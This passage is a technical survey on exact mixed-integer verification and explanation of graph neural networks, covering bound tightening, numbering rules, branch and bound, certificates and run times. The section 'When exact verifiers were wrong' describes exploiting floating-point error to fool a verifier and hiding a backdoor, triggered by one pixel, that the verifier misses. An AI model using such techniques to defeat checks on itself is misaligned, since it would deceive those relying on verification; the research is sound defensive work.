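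With a larger budget, the calculation for the mean covers each split between removals and additions, using the most extreme values for each. Liu and colleagues prove that these ranges are tight, meaning that if the neighbours can take any values in their own ranges, some choice of neighbours within the budget reaches each bound. The ranges can still widen across three layers because the neighbours' values depend on one another. On Cora, tightening reduced the average width in the third layer from 66 to 42 for the mean, but only from 105 to 92 for the sum.

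Tight ranges also allow a verifier to leave out layers. GNNev first encodes only the end of the network and lets the inputs to that part vary freely within their ranges. If no attack succeeds in this looser problem, the network is robust and the search ends. Otherwise GNNev adds the preceding layer and tries again. With one deleted edge allowed, it solved all 600 ENZYMES instances within five minutes each, while SCIP-MPNN with Gurobi solved 572. With two deletions allowed, GNNev solved 495 and SCIP-MPNN solved 491.

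Liu and colleagues also report that a newer verifier, RobLight, outperforms GNNev on changes to edges. RobLight uses branch and bound with its own bound propagation instead of integer programming. They say it cannot produce the certificates that integer programming allows.

### Ranges for a search without a reference graph

A model-level search has no original graph from which to count changes. If the budget is large enough to reach every graph, static tightening gives the same ranges as interval propagation. The search for a pair of similar graphs also lacks a fixed reference, because the solver chooses both graphs.

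A limit on degree can replace a budget. If no atom may have more than four neighbours, the static formula applies with the empty graph as the reference and a budget of four. For an atom with seven possible neighbours, each contributing between −1 and 1, the limit narrows the range of their sum from [−7, 7] to [−4, 4]. But it would also exclude some graphs from the search, including the mutagens with six or more atoms that MIPExplainer returned.

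The bounds also depend on the aggregation function. If all five edges in the GNNev example are undecided, the sum lies between −5 and 15. The maximum and the mean lie between −3 and 5 if the node has at least one neighbour, because a single neighbour is enough to reach either bound. Adding more possible neighbours with similar values widens the range of the sum but not that of the maximum or the mean.

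Bounds can still be tightened during branch and bound, because this can use the solver's decisions and needs no budget. In the toy layer, node 2's value before ReLU is 2 − ½(a₁₂ + 4a₂₃), which lies between −0.5 and 2. Once the solver sets a₂₃ = 0, the range narrows to between 1.5 and 2, so the unit is on throughout that part of the search.

Optimisation-based bound tightening also works without a reference graph. For each unit, it solves two extra problems to find the smallest and largest pre-ReLU values that the earlier layers allow. This produced the tight ranges in the digit networks. Zhao and colleagues kept the binary variables in these problems, gave each problem 30 seconds, and stopped early once a bound showed that the unit was always on or off. Their rolling-horizon version includes only the few layers just before the unit. It solved 80 of the 85 problems in an average of 155 seconds,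 compared with 202 for the version that includes all earlier layers and 712 for interval propagation.

Those times relied on 512 processor threads running in parallel. The eight-node MUTAG program has up to 792 ReLU units and would require solving up to 1,584 extra problems, most of which would also contain unknown edges. Hojny and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation because it solves only relaxations. On robust instances it found tighter ranges than static tightening, but the solver was about as fast with either. They note that other researchers have seen tighter ranges slow a solver down.

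For dense networks, methods such as CROWN are a middle option. They bound each unit by linear functions of the previous layer's outputs, which is fast and gives much tighter bounds than interval propagation. Zhao and colleagues settled 62 problems with CROWN. Hojny and colleagues explain that such methods are hard to apply when the graph is unknown, because edge variables multiply the outputs of one layer before they reach the next, which makes the connection between layers nonlinear.

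### Why duplicate numberings slow the search

Even with perfect ranges, the solver may have to examine the same graph under as many as N! numberings, where N is the number of nodes. The number is lower if swapping some of the nodes leaves the adjacency matrix unchanged. A star with N nodes has only N adjacency matrices, and a complete graph, in which every pair of nodes is joined, has only one.

Suppose the solver has already found the optimal graph under one numbering. Any part of the search that contains this graph under another numbering has an upper bound at least as high as the optimum, and the solver must keep splitting that part until the bound falls to the optimum. It must also rule out every numbering of every graph that is nearly as good. Gaines and colleagues give this as one reason their solver took much longer to prove that a star was optimal than to prove that a complete graph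 was.

### Rules that select a numbering

Zhang and colleagues add three families of constraints, which they state for nodes numbered from 0 to N − 1.

The connectivity rule, described earlier, requires every node except node 0 to have an edge to a node with a smaller number.

A second rule chooses the starting node, node 0. The modeller picks a function of the node features, and node 0 must have the smallest value of that function. For molecules, Zhang and colleagues read each atom's list of zeros and ones as a binary number. The rule works best when few nodes tie for the smallest value. In Shapes all nodes have the same feature, so a rule based on features would remove no duplicate numberings. Gaines and colleagues instead require node 0 to have the most neighbours, which is a linear constraint on A.

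The ordering rule numbers the remaining nodes by their neighbours. Give neighbour u a weight of 2^(N−u−1). For each v from 1 to N − 2, the rule is:

Σᵤ 2^(N−u−1) aᵤ,ᵥ ≥ Σᵤ 2^(N−u−1) aᵤ,ᵥ₊₁

Both sums leave out u = v and u = v + 1. With five nodes, neighbours 0 to 4 have weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A node joined to nodes 0 and 4 has a total of 17, which is more than the 14 for a node joined to nodes 1, 2 and 3. Each weight exceeds the sum of all smaller ones, so the comparison depends on the lowest-numbered neighbour that the two nodes do not share.

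The rule ignores the edge between v and v + 1 because counting it would exclude the complete graph under every numbering. In a complete graph, v and v + 1 share all their other neighbours. The total for v + 1 would include the weight of v, and the total for v would include the smaller weight of v + 1, so v would always have the lower total.

The path on three nodes shows the rules at work:

| Middle node | Edges | Connectivity rule | Ordering rule | Node 0 has most neighbours |
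|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–1, 0–2 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 1 | 0–1, 1–2 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| 2 | 0–2, 1–2 | Violated | Violated | Violated |

With node 2 in the middle, node 1 has no edge to node 0, which breaks the connectivity rule. That leaves two numberings, and requiring node 0 to have the most neighbours reduces them to one.

### Why every graph keeps a valid numbering

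If the rules excluded every numbering of a graph, the solver could miss the best graph and still report a proof of optimality. Zhang and colleagues show that this cannot happen by giving a procedure that numbers any graph in a way that satisfies the rules.

The procedure assigns 0 to any chosen node, then assigns the remaining numbers one at a time. At each step, it gives the unnumbered nodes temporary ranks based on which numbered nodes they are joined to. It then gives the next number to the node whose neighbours come first under the combined numbers and ranks.

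The proof is by contradiction. If the finished numbering breaks the ordering rule, there is a first consecutive pair, u and v, that does so. Here u comes just before v, but v's neighbours come earlier in the order than u's. The proof then compares the two lists of neighbours, leaving out u and v themselves, up to the first place where they differ.

If u's list ends there, v has all of u's neighbours and at least one more. The procedure would then have numbered v first, which is a contradiction.

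Otherwise, let u′ and v′ be the neighbours of u and v at that place. The finished numbering puts v′ before u′. But the procedure chose u over v, so at that step u′ ranked no lower than v′. Once u is numbered, u′ gains a numbered neighbour and v′ does not, since v′ is not joined to u, so u′ now ranks strictly ahead of v′. Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure never reverses such a strict ranking, so u′ must receive the smaller number, which contradicts the finished numbering.

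Since the argument holds for any choice of node 0, the modeller can assign 0 to the atom with the smallest feature value or to the node with the most neighbours. Zhang and colleagues also prove that on a connected graph, every numbering that satisfies the ordering rule satisfies the connectivity rule. The connectivity rule is still needed to exclude disconnected graphs.

### How many duplicates the rules remove

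Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rules on a graph with six nodes that all have different features. It has 720 numberings. The connectivity rule leaves 636, fixing node 0 leaves 120, and the ordering rule leaves 4.

They also used Gurobi to count every feasible structure for small molecules. The table gives the counts for QM7, with the connectivity rule as the starting point.

| Atoms | Connectivity rule only | With a rule for node 0 | With all three rules |
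|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 112 | 37 | 37 |
| 4 | 3,323 | 726 | 416 |
| 5 | 67,020 | 11,747 | 3,003 |
| 6 | More than 2.5 million | 443,757 | 50,951 |

For five atoms, the additional rules remove 96% of the structures without losing any molecules. For six atoms, Gurobi had not finished the first count after 48 hours.

Solvers have their own methods for finding symmetry, but these work on the program and not on the input graph. They search for rearrangements of the variables and constraints that leave the program unchanged. Four atoms have only 24 numberings, but the corresponding program in Zhang and colleagues' experiments has 1,027 variables, and renumbering the atoms moves edges, features and hidden values all at once. The solver must find these 24 rearrangements among all possible rearrangements of the 1,027 variables, whereas the modeller knows them from the start.

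The search for pairs of graphs can safely impose the numbering rules on G₁ alone, because any valid renumbering of G₁ can also apply to G₂. Imposing the rules on both graphs could exclude some pairs, because the distance between G₁ and G₂ counts the edges that differ when both graphs use the same numbering. For example, suppose that a nitrogen atom has the most neighbours in G₁, and that moving one bond gives a carbon atom the most neighbours in G₂. No shared numbering could then make node 0 the best-connected atom in both graphs.

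### A stronger ordering rule

*Beyond Adjacency* (Zhang and Misener, 2025) extends the ordering rule to node 0, so the modeller no longer has to choose a starting node. The inequality is the same, but v starts from 0 instead of 1. On the three-node path, this rule alone leaves only the numbering with node 0 in the middle. On the six-node example, it again leaves 4 of the 720 numberings.

They counted the connected graphs that satisfy the new rule when nodes have no features. The last column gives the number of graphs that differ by more than their numbering, which is the fewest any rule could leave.

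| Nodes | Without the rule | With the rule | Different graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 38 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 728 | 31 | 21 |
| 6 | 26,704 | 262 | 112 |
| 7 | 1,866,256 | 3,628 | 853 |

The rule removes every duplicate numbering for graphs with up to four nodes. At seven nodes, it removes 99.8% of the adjacency matrices, but about four remain for each graph.

Zhang and Misener warn that the powers of two may cause numerical problems in larger graphs. With eight nodes, the largest weight is 128, which is harmless. With 18 nodes, about the size of an average MUTAG compound, it is 131,072. By default, Gurobi accepts an edge variable that differs from 0 or 1 by up to 0.00001. Multiplying that deviation by 131,072 changes the total by 1.3, more than the smallest weight in the sum. The solver could then accept a numbering that breaks the rule or reject one that obeys it. One alternative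 is to enforce the ordering directly during branch and bound, without large coefficients.

The paper also offers a richer encoding of the graph. Extra variables record which nodes exist, which nodes can reach each other, how far apart they are, and which nodes lie on a shortest path between them. A user could restrict the search to graphs in which no two nodes are more than three edges apart, for example, or let the solver choose the number of nodes within a range. The full encoding needs on the order of n³ variables. A simpler version for connected graphs records only distances from node 0 and needs on the order of n². In this version, each node except node 0 must have a neighbour exactly one step closer to node 0. A search that needs connected graphs but no distances can keep the original connectivity rule, which adds no variables.

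## Solving the program and reading its certificate

Even with tight ranges and few duplicate numberings, the solver still has to search the program by branch and bound.

### Branch and bound step by step

Gaines and colleagues set out the basic procedure. The solver keeps a queue of subproblems, which at first contains only the whole program, and an incumbent, the best valid graph found so far. It repeats these steps until the queue is empty:

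1. Take a subproblem from the queue and solve its relaxation. The optimum is an upper bound on the margin of every graph in that subproblem.
2. If the relaxation has no solution, or its optimum is no higher than the incumbent's margin, discard the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, if every binary variable is 0 or 1, the solution describes a real graph, which becomes the new incumbent.
4. If some binary variable has a fractional value, choose one such variable and add two subproblems to the queue, one with the variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1.

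The two new subproblems together contain every graph in the old one, but neither contains the fractional solution. At any moment, the largest bound among the unfinished subproblems limits how much better any graph can be than the incumbent. The search must end because there are finitely many binary variables to fix, but the number of subproblems can grow exponentially.

### The three-node program solved

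In the three-node network encoded earlier, each node with degree k contributes k − 1.5v to the margin, where v ≥ 0 and v ≥ k − 1. Suppose the solver's initial incumbent is the triangle, which has a margin of 1.5.

The relaxation of the whole program sets every edge to ½. Each node then has degree 1, so every v can be 0 and the margin is 3. The margin cannot be higher, because k − 1.5v is at most k − v, which is at most 1 for each node.

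The solver now branches on the edge between nodes 1 and 2. With a₁₂ = 0, the relaxation sets the other two edges to 1. This solution is a valid graph, the path with node 3 in the middle, and its margin of 2.5 makes it the new incumbent. With a₁₂ = 1, the relaxation's optimum is also 2.5, which it can reach by setting the other two edges to ½. The solver does not need to split this subproblem, because no graph in it can beat 2.5. The queue is now empty, so the path is optimal.

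| Relaxation solved | Its optimum | Incumbent's margin | Best margin not ruled out | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All graphs | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 100% |
| a₁₂ = 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 20% |
| a₁₂ = 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0% |

In the second row, the solver has not ruled out a margin of 3, because it has not yet searched the graphs with a₁₂ = 1.

Commercial solvers also add cutting planes, which are constraints that every real graph satisfies but the current fractional solution does not. Any two edges on three nodes share a node, and that node has v = 1. Every real graph therefore satisfies:

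v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ a₁₂ + a₁₃ + a₂₃ − 1

With every edge at ½ and every v at 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is ½. Adding this constraint lowers the first bound from 3 to 2.5, so a solver that has already found the path can stop without branching.

### Starting from a known graph

A solver needs an incumbent, meaning a valid solution it has already found, before it can use bounds to discard candidates. Finding the first one can be hard because every hidden value has to agree with the edges and features. Gaines and colleagues found that this search sometimes took longer than the optimisation that followed.

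A warm start avoids this. The user picks any allowed graph, runs it through the network and copies the intermediate values into the program's variables. For the triangle, the forward pass gives u = 2 and v = 1 at every node, and each binary variable z must be 1.

The starting graph must also obey the numbering rules, or the solver will reject it. Once the user has given the number 0 to the node with the most neighbours, the procedure from Zhang and colleagues' proof can renumber the graph.

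To warm-start a search near a decision boundary, the user needs a graph whose two logits are within δ of each other, but may not know one. Gaines and colleagues suggest first minimising the gap between the logits, as in the test for whether such a graph exists. The linear form minimises a new variable t subject to t ≥ f₁ − f₂ and t ≥ f₂ − f₁. As soon as t falls to δ, the current graph can serve as the warm start for the original problem.

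Each run in the experiments started from a random graph, made by connecting the nodes in a line and adding each other possible edge with probability ½. The starting graph was random so that any resemblance to the target class could not come from it. A user who cares more about speed could start from the best graph that GNNInterpreter finds, which would let the solver discard more subproblems early. If the search finishes, the starting graph cannot change the best margin, but it may affect which of several tied graphs the solver returns.

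### Reading a run

While it runs, a solver reports the incumbent's margin, the upper bound and the gap between them. The relative gap is that gap divided by the absolute value of the incumbent's margin. By default, Gurobi stops once the relative gap is at most 0.0001. The best eight-atom mutagen found has a margin of 93, so another graph could still beat it by up to about 0.009.

Relative gaps are misleading when the objective is near zero. If a solver minimising the distance to a boundary has an incumbent of 0.001 and a lower bound of 0, the relative gap is 100%, but the graph it has found is within 0.001 of the best possible distance. The absolute gap is the better guide in such cases.

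The incumbent usually improves in a few jumps, while the bound falls slowly. Gaines and colleagues report that on MUTAG the solver generally found its best graph much earlier than it could prove that graph optimal. A user who stops early may therefore lose only the proof, but can't know this for a particular run without finishing it.

A run that hits its time limit still limits how far the returned graph's score can be from the optimum. If a search for an eight-atom non-mutagen stops with an incumbent of 15.6 and an upper bound of 20, the returned graph scores at most 4.4 below the optimum. A positive incumbent also proves that the network assigns at least one graph of that size to the class, while a negative upper bound would prove that it assigns none.

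Gaines and colleagues write that their MUTAG graphs were often extremely close to the upper bound. But their tables give only logits and running times, not final bounds, so a reader cannot work out the guarantee for a particular graph. For six-atom non-mutagens, all five runs reached the time limit with the same graph. This agreement is encouraging, but it does not bound the margins of the unexamined graphs.

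### What the certificate covers

A finished run certifies that no graph with n nodes that satisfies the stated constraints has a margin for this network that exceeds the returned graph's by more than the solver's tolerance. The certificate depends on the trained weights, the objective, the number of nodes, the limits on the node features and every other constraint. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start produces new weights, and the old certificate does not apply to them. Similarly, Liu and colleagues call their verifier GNNev exact only with respect to the set of edges that the attacker may change.

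Within these conditions, the bound can also help judge graphs from other methods. One such method, PAGE, looks for subgraphs that the training graphs of a class have in common. On five-node acyclic graphs, its result has the same logits as the optimum that Gaines and colleagues report, with a margin of 20.9. When they allowed eight nodes, PAGE returned a graph with the same logits, but the best margin at that size is 25.2. Without the optimum, we could not tell that PAGE had succeeded at five nodes and fallen short at eight.

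The certificate does not show that the best graph is unique. Branch and bound discards any subproblem that can only equal the incumbent, as it did with a₁₂ = 1 in the three-node example. To look for ties, the user can exclude the returned graph and solve again. For the path with node 3 in the middle, the extra constraint is:

a₁₂ + (1 − a₁₃) + (1 − a₂₃) ≥ 1

At least one edge must now differ, so the solver returns the same path with another node in the middle, again with a margin of 2.5. Once the user has excluded all three numberings of the path, the best remaining graph is the single edge, with a margin of 2. The path is therefore the only best graph, and its margin is 0.5 higher than that of the next best. On larger graphs, the numbering rules leave fewer duplicates to exclude.

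Gaines and colleagues describe all their runs on cyclic and acyclic graphs as optimal, but at least one of the five runs for six-node acyclic graphs returned a graph that was not. The five runs did not all return the same graph, and the paper attributes small differences between runs to ties. If the runs had tied, their margins would be equal, so the two logits would rise and fall together by the same amount and have the same standard deviation. The reported standard deviations are 1.5 for the cyclic logit and 2.0 for the acyclic one, so the margins must differ by about 1 or more, on an average of 20. Gurobi's default gap allows a difference of only 0.002. The paper does not explain why a run fell short of the optimum, and a numerical error is one possible cause.

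### Rounding and tolerances

Solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, and they accept small violations of the constraints. Gurobi's tolerance of 0.00001 for binary variables can break the numbering rules in larger graphs, and it also affects big-M constraints. If a ReLU unit's output x has an upper bound of 1,000, one of its constraints is x ≤ 1,000z, where z should be 0 when the unit is off. If the solver accepts z = 0.00001 instead, the unit can output 0.01. Tighter bounds reduce this error as well as the solving time.

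The simplest safeguard is to round the returned edges and atom types to whole numbers and run the graph through the original network to compute the graph's margin. A large difference from the solver's value is a sign of a problem. This check is even more important for MIPExplainer, whose certificates apply to networks with weights below 0.00001 set to zero.

But this checks only the incumbent. The upper bound applies to all the other graphs too, most of which the solver discarded without examining individually. If a rounding error made it discard a better graph, that graph does not appear in the output. Pruning small weights from the network causes a similar problem, because a pruned weight may matter more for some discarded graph than for the incumbent. Applying the bound to the original network requires a limit on how much pruning can change any graph's margin, as with approximated activation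 functions.

For very small graphs, the user can check the bound by brute force. There are only 112 different connected graphs on six nodes and 11,117 on eight. If the nodes have no distinguishing features, as in Shapes, a computer can quickly run all of them through the network. This would also show which six-node acyclic graph is best. With seven atom types, there are at most 13 million connected candidates with six atoms, which is still manageable, but up to 64 billion with eight.

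### When exact verifiers were wrong

Research on image classifiers shows that wrong bounds are a practical concern. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, MIPVerify. It uses Gurobi to minimise the margin of the correct class over all images close to a given one, and reports the network as robust if the minimum is positive.

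Jia and Rinard darkened each image until MIPVerify only just certified the network as robust. They then found a nearby image with a margin close to zero and made tiny random changes to its pixels, hoping that rounding errors in the network's calculations would change the predicted class. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network operations. In 82 of these 320 cases, they found a misclassified image inside the region that MIPVerify had certified as safe.

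The largest margin they overcame in this way was 0.00032. An error of that size hardly matters for a mutagen with a margin of 48. It could matter when a user wants to know which of two nearly tied graphs is better, or whether any graph lies very close to a boundary.

Much larger errors are possible if someone designs the network to cause them. In floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because the first addition rounds the 1 away. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a small network whose classification depends on such a sum. They ran the verifier MIPVerify on 8,500 versions of the network with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. Every time, it reported that no input could change the predicted class, although such inputs existed.

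They also spread the multiplication over 20 or 50 layers with ordinary-looking weights, because weights as large as 2⁵⁴ are easy to spot. This still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers in the vast majority of cases. They then showed that such a network could hide a backdoor in an image classifier, triggered by a single bright pixel in the corner. Adding very small perturbations to the weights defeats this attack, but they conjecture that other attacks exist.

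Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, and Zombori and colleagues note that trained weights normally tolerate small perturbations. Rounding will probably shift the bound only slightly when someone is explaining their own GNN, but a bound from a floating-point solver is much weaker evidence when they are auditing a GNN from a supplier they do not trust.

Exact arithmetic in the solver would not remove the problem entirely, because the network itself runs in floating point, and its output can depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. In an example from slides by the car-parts manufacturer Continental (2026), (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 comes out as 2⁵³, while (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ comes out as 2⁵³ + 2. The slides describe two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for the order of operations.

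### Proofs that another program can check

A solver can record a proof of its bound that a simpler program can check without repeating the search. In the three-node example, the proof that no margin exceeds 2.5 has two cases.

If a₁₂ = 0, then v₃ ≥ a₁₃ + a₂₃ − 1 and the other two v are at least 0, so:

m ≤ 2(a₁₃ + a₂₃) − 1.5(a₁₃ + a₂₃ − 1) = 1.5 + 0.5(a₁₃ + a₂₃) ≤ 2.5

If a₁₂ = 1, then v₁ ≥ a₁₃ and v₂ ≥ a₂₃. Since v₃ is at least 0 and at least a₁₃ + a₂₃ − 1, it is also true that 1.5v₃ ≥ 0.5(a₁₃ + a₂₃ − 1), so:

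m ≤ 2 + 2(a₁₃ + a₂₃) − 1.5(a₁₃ + a₂₃) − 0.5(a₁₃ + a₂₃ − 1) = 2.5

In each case, we multiply some of the program's constraints by constants and add them up. The solver does the hard part, finding good multipliers, when it solves the relaxation. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a computer can do exactly with fractions. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility, which they do here because a₁₂ is either 0 or 1.

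VIPR is a file format for proofs of this kind. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* explains that virtually all available solvers rely on floating-point arithmetic, so they can neither guarantee their results nor produce certificates that others can verify. Version 10.0, from November 2025, added a mode that solves mixed-integer linear programs exactly when all the input numbers are rational. This mode combines floating-point and exact calculations for speed, and can write a VIPR file as it runs. One of the available VIPR checkers has been formally verified. The certificate does not cover presolving, the simplification a solver does before the search.

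*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) gives an idea of the storage and processor time that certificates require. It describes a proof of one case of Chvátal's conjecture, which concerns families of overlapping sets. The proof splits the problem into 38 parts, each with its own VIPR certificate. The certificate files total 14 GB and took 1,970 seconds of processor time to check. An earlier attempt solved the same case as a single problem but did not record a certificate, which would have exceeded 1 TB. The division into 38 parts was also checked, but it has no machine-checkable certificate.

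*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a similar rule for neural networks, under which a verifier may use a bound to discard a subproblem only after a checker has confirmed the bound in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest a less demanding option, a solver that rounds every calculation in the safe direction. This works because any valid multipliers give a true bound, even if rounding has made them slightly worse than the best ones.

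A correct VIPR file proves a result only about the program given to the solver. *RPX* (2026) treats the relation between two integer programs as something to be proved separately, and introduces certificates for it. For a GNN, the VIPR file does not prove that the constraints were derived correctly from the trained weights. Gaines and colleagues printed a bound formula with the wrong sign. If a modeller used it, the program could exclude the best graph, and a checker would still accept the proof.

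Jia and Rinard foresaw this in 2020 and listed three obstacles to exact solving for neural networks. The solver might be too slow, the ranges would also have to be calculated exactly, and the result would hold only for a network that ran in exact arithmetic. The ranges are the easiest to fix, because every floating-point weight can be written exactly as a fraction and interval propagation needs only simple arithmetic. Whether exact solvers are fast enough for GNN explanations remains an open question. Gaines et al. and Liu et al. both used Gurobi, so their published bounds come from floating-point calculations and have no independently checkable proof.

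## How large a network and graph can be solved

Gaines and colleagues ran MIPExplainer on six networks with 594 to 5,898 parameters and searched for graphs of five to eight nodes. They ran each search five times on a 32-processor machine, with a two-hour limit per run. The networks are small, and the graphs are much smaller than typical inputs. The average graph in REDDIT-BINARY, a collection of online comment threads, has 430 nodes.

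### Run times from five to eight nodes

The table gives average run times in seconds for some of the classes. In the Reddit data, each node is a user, and an edge joins two users if one replied to the other. The neural network separates discussion forums from question-and-answer forums. NCI1 is a collection of compounds tested for their effect on the growth of human lung tumour cells.

| Class | Parameters | 5 nodes | 6 nodes | 7 nodes | 8 nodes |
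|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 730 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Acyclic | 730 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 144 |
| Lollipop | 757 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 84.9 | 396 |
| Reddit, discussion | 594 | 5.8 | 26.7 | 140 | 1,022 |
| Reddit, question-and-answer | 594 | 17.0 | 130 | 569 | 4,867 |
| Mutagen | 5,770 | 644 | 2,345 | 2,838 | 6,685 |
| Non-mutagen | 5,770 | 4,093 | limit | limit | limit |
| NCI1, both classes | 5,898 | limit | limit | limit | limit |

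Increasing the graph from five nodes to eight multiplies the solving time by 29 for acyclic graphs, 118 for lollipops and 286 for question-and-answer threads. Over the same range, the number of adjacency matrices grows by a factor of about 262,000, so the solver avoids most of the extra work. Even so, if the time for question-and-answer threads kept growing by its average factor of 6.6 per node, nine nodes would take about nine hours and ten nodes about two and a half days.

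The number of parameters is a poor predictor of run time. The Reddit network is the smallest of the six, but it takes longer than the Shapes network, probably because it has four message-passing layers instead of two. With eight nodes, it needs 1,344 product variables, compared with 896 for Shapes, and its ranges can widen over more layers. The NCI1 network has the same architecture as the MUTAG network except for one additional atom type, which adds only 128 weights. All 40 NCI1 runs hit the limit, including those with five atoms, but every five-atom MUTAG run finished, so the trained weights evidently have a large effect on run time.

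Methods without a guarantee are usually faster. GNNInterpreter took less than 8 seconds for each Shapes graph and XGNN less than 21, although these times depend on how many iterations the user allows. D4Explainer, which trains a second model to generate graphs by removing noise, took nearly two hours. Both D4Explainer and PAGE ran out of memory on the Reddit data. MIPExplainer does not use the training data, so its run time does not depend on the number or size of the graphs in the dataset.

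### How many MUTAG runs finished

Gaines and colleagues write that they could verify almost none of their MUTAG graphs as optimal, but their run times do not support this. They report the time to convergence unless a run hit the 7,200-second limit, and several MUTAG averages are far below that limit. For mutagens with five, six or seven atoms and non-mutagens with five, the averages and standard deviations are too low for any of the five runs to have hit the limit.

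The five runs for eight-atom mutagens took 6,685 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1,155. Because the ceiling was about 7,202 seconds, a standard deviation this large is possible only if four runs hit the limit and the fifth finished after about 4,620 seconds. In total, 21 of the 40 MUTAG runs must have finished. The paper does not explain the contradiction, so anyone who needs a proof for a particular MUTAG graph would have to rerun the search.

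### Earlier runs on molecules

The molecular-design experiments of Zhang and colleagues reached a similar size two years earlier. From the layer sizes they report, their QM7 network has about 2,200 parameters and their QM9 network about 6,300. They used a desktop processor with a ten-hour limit. The table covers the big-M formulation with all the numbering rules, and its average times include only runs that finished.

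| Atoms | QM7: finished of 50 | QM9: finished of 50 | QM9: average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 167 s |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 1,127 s |
| 6 | 47 | 50 | 1,985 s |
| 7 | 49 | 49 | 6,586 s |
| 8 | 12 | 29 | 17,864 s |

The larger network was again no harder to solve, since more of the eight-atom runs finished on QM9 than on QM7. On QM9, the solver first found the optimal eight-atom molecule after 57 minutes on average and needed another four hours to prove it was optimal. Without the additional numbering rules, only one of the 100 seven-atom runs finished, and none of the eight-atom runs did.

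No published study appears to have certified an optimal explanation graph with more than eight nodes. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) describes the related field of robustness verification as limited to very small GNNs, such as those with three layers.

### Scoring every graph instead

At these sizes, the brute-force check described earlier, which scores every candidate and keeps the best, can often replace the solver. In Shapes, the Reddit data and the set of cyclic and acyclic graphs, every node has the same feature, so the only candidates are the connected graphs, of which there are 21 with five nodes and 11,117 with eight. Scoring 11,117 graphs with such a small network should take less than a second, whereas the solver needed 81 minutes for eight-node question-and-answer threads. Brute force also uses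 the original network to score candidates, so the result does not depend on big-M constants or solver tolerances.

The same approach works for pairs of similar graphs. With seven nodes and up to three changed edges, each of the 853 connected graphs has at most 1,562 partners, including itself, so there are no more than about 1.3 million pairs.

Atom types make the list much longer, because with seven types each graph on n nodes has at most 7ⁿ versions. Symmetric graphs have fewer. The complete graph on five nodes, for example, has 462 versions instead of 16,807, because only the number of atoms of each type matters. The next table uses the upper limit and assumes that the computer scores a million graphs per second. For graphs with eight atoms, scoring at that rate with the MUTAG network would take about 41 billion multiplications per second, which is modest for 32 processors.

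| Atoms | Candidates, at most | Time to score them all | MIPExplainer, mutagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 353,000 | under 1 s | 11 min |
| 6 | 13 million | 13 s | 39 min |
| 7 | 702 million | 12 min | 47 min |
| 8 | 64 billion | 18 h | 77 min in one run, over 2 h in four |

By this estimate, integer programming becomes worthwhile at about eight atoms. A program that scored ten million graphs per second would finish the eight-atom list in under two hours but would need 12 days for nine atoms. NCI1 has eight atom types, so there are at most 688,000 candidates with five atoms. Scoring them all would take about a second and would settle a question that the solver had not resolved after two hours.

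If all nodes have the same feature, listing remains practical for larger graphs. Listing the roughly one billion connected graphs on 11 nodes would take 17 minutes, and listing the 164 billion on 12 nodes would take nearly two days. If the solver's times kept growing at their average rates, 12 nodes would take about four hours for acyclic graphs, three days for lollipops and over three months for question-and-answer threads. Integer programming might therefore become faster than listing at around 12 nodes for the easier classes, but this estimate extrapolates four nodes beyond the data.

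Chemical rules also shorten the list of candidate structures. Zhang and colleagues counted 504,952 seven-atom structures that satisfy their rules for QM7, including some duplicates. A computer could score these in about a second, while the solver took three hours on average to find the best one. But producing the list can be harder than scoring it. Gurobi had not finished listing the eight-atom structures after 48 hours, although a program written specifically to generate molecules would probably be faster.

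Listing graphs and scoring each one also gains an advantage over the integer program as the network grows. The time to score a graph grows in proportion to the number of multiplications in the network. In the integer program, each additional ReLU unit can add a binary variable, and each binary variable doubles the search in the worst case.

### What the solver offers besides speed

Listing every possible input fails when features are continuous. Suppose each of five atoms has an electric charge between −1 and 1. Testing 100 values per atom would give ten billion combinations per graph, and a higher score could still lie between the tested values. The integer program includes the charges as bounded variables, so it covers the whole range.

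The solver can also use side constraints during the search. A user might fix a ring of six carbon atoms and ask for the best three atoms to attach, or limit the total number of bonds. Each rule is a linear constraint that can help the solver discard many graphs at once. A listing program benefits only if the programmer builds the rule into how it generates graphs. Otherwise it must generate the forbidden graphs and then reject them.

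A solver run that is stopped early also gives an upper bound on every graph's score, whereas checking graphs one by one gives no bound on those not yet checked.

### Why the search is hard

Better software cannot remove these limits entirely. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work proved exact verification of ReLU networks to be NP-hard in general. It is also NP-hard for GNNs with continuous features, even on a graph with one node, where the message-passing layers act as dense layers.

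If the features are constant, the difficulty comes from the number of nodes, because as nodes are added there are soon too many possible graphs to list, even for a small network. Lu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an attacker can change a node's predicted class by altering edges, even if the GNN is fixed and only the graph varies. Searching for an explanation is a similar problem when the user fixes the features and some of the edges.

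### Why the number of nodes needs a limit

Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that, when the number of nodes is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every GNN that classifies whole graphs whether some graph produces a given output.

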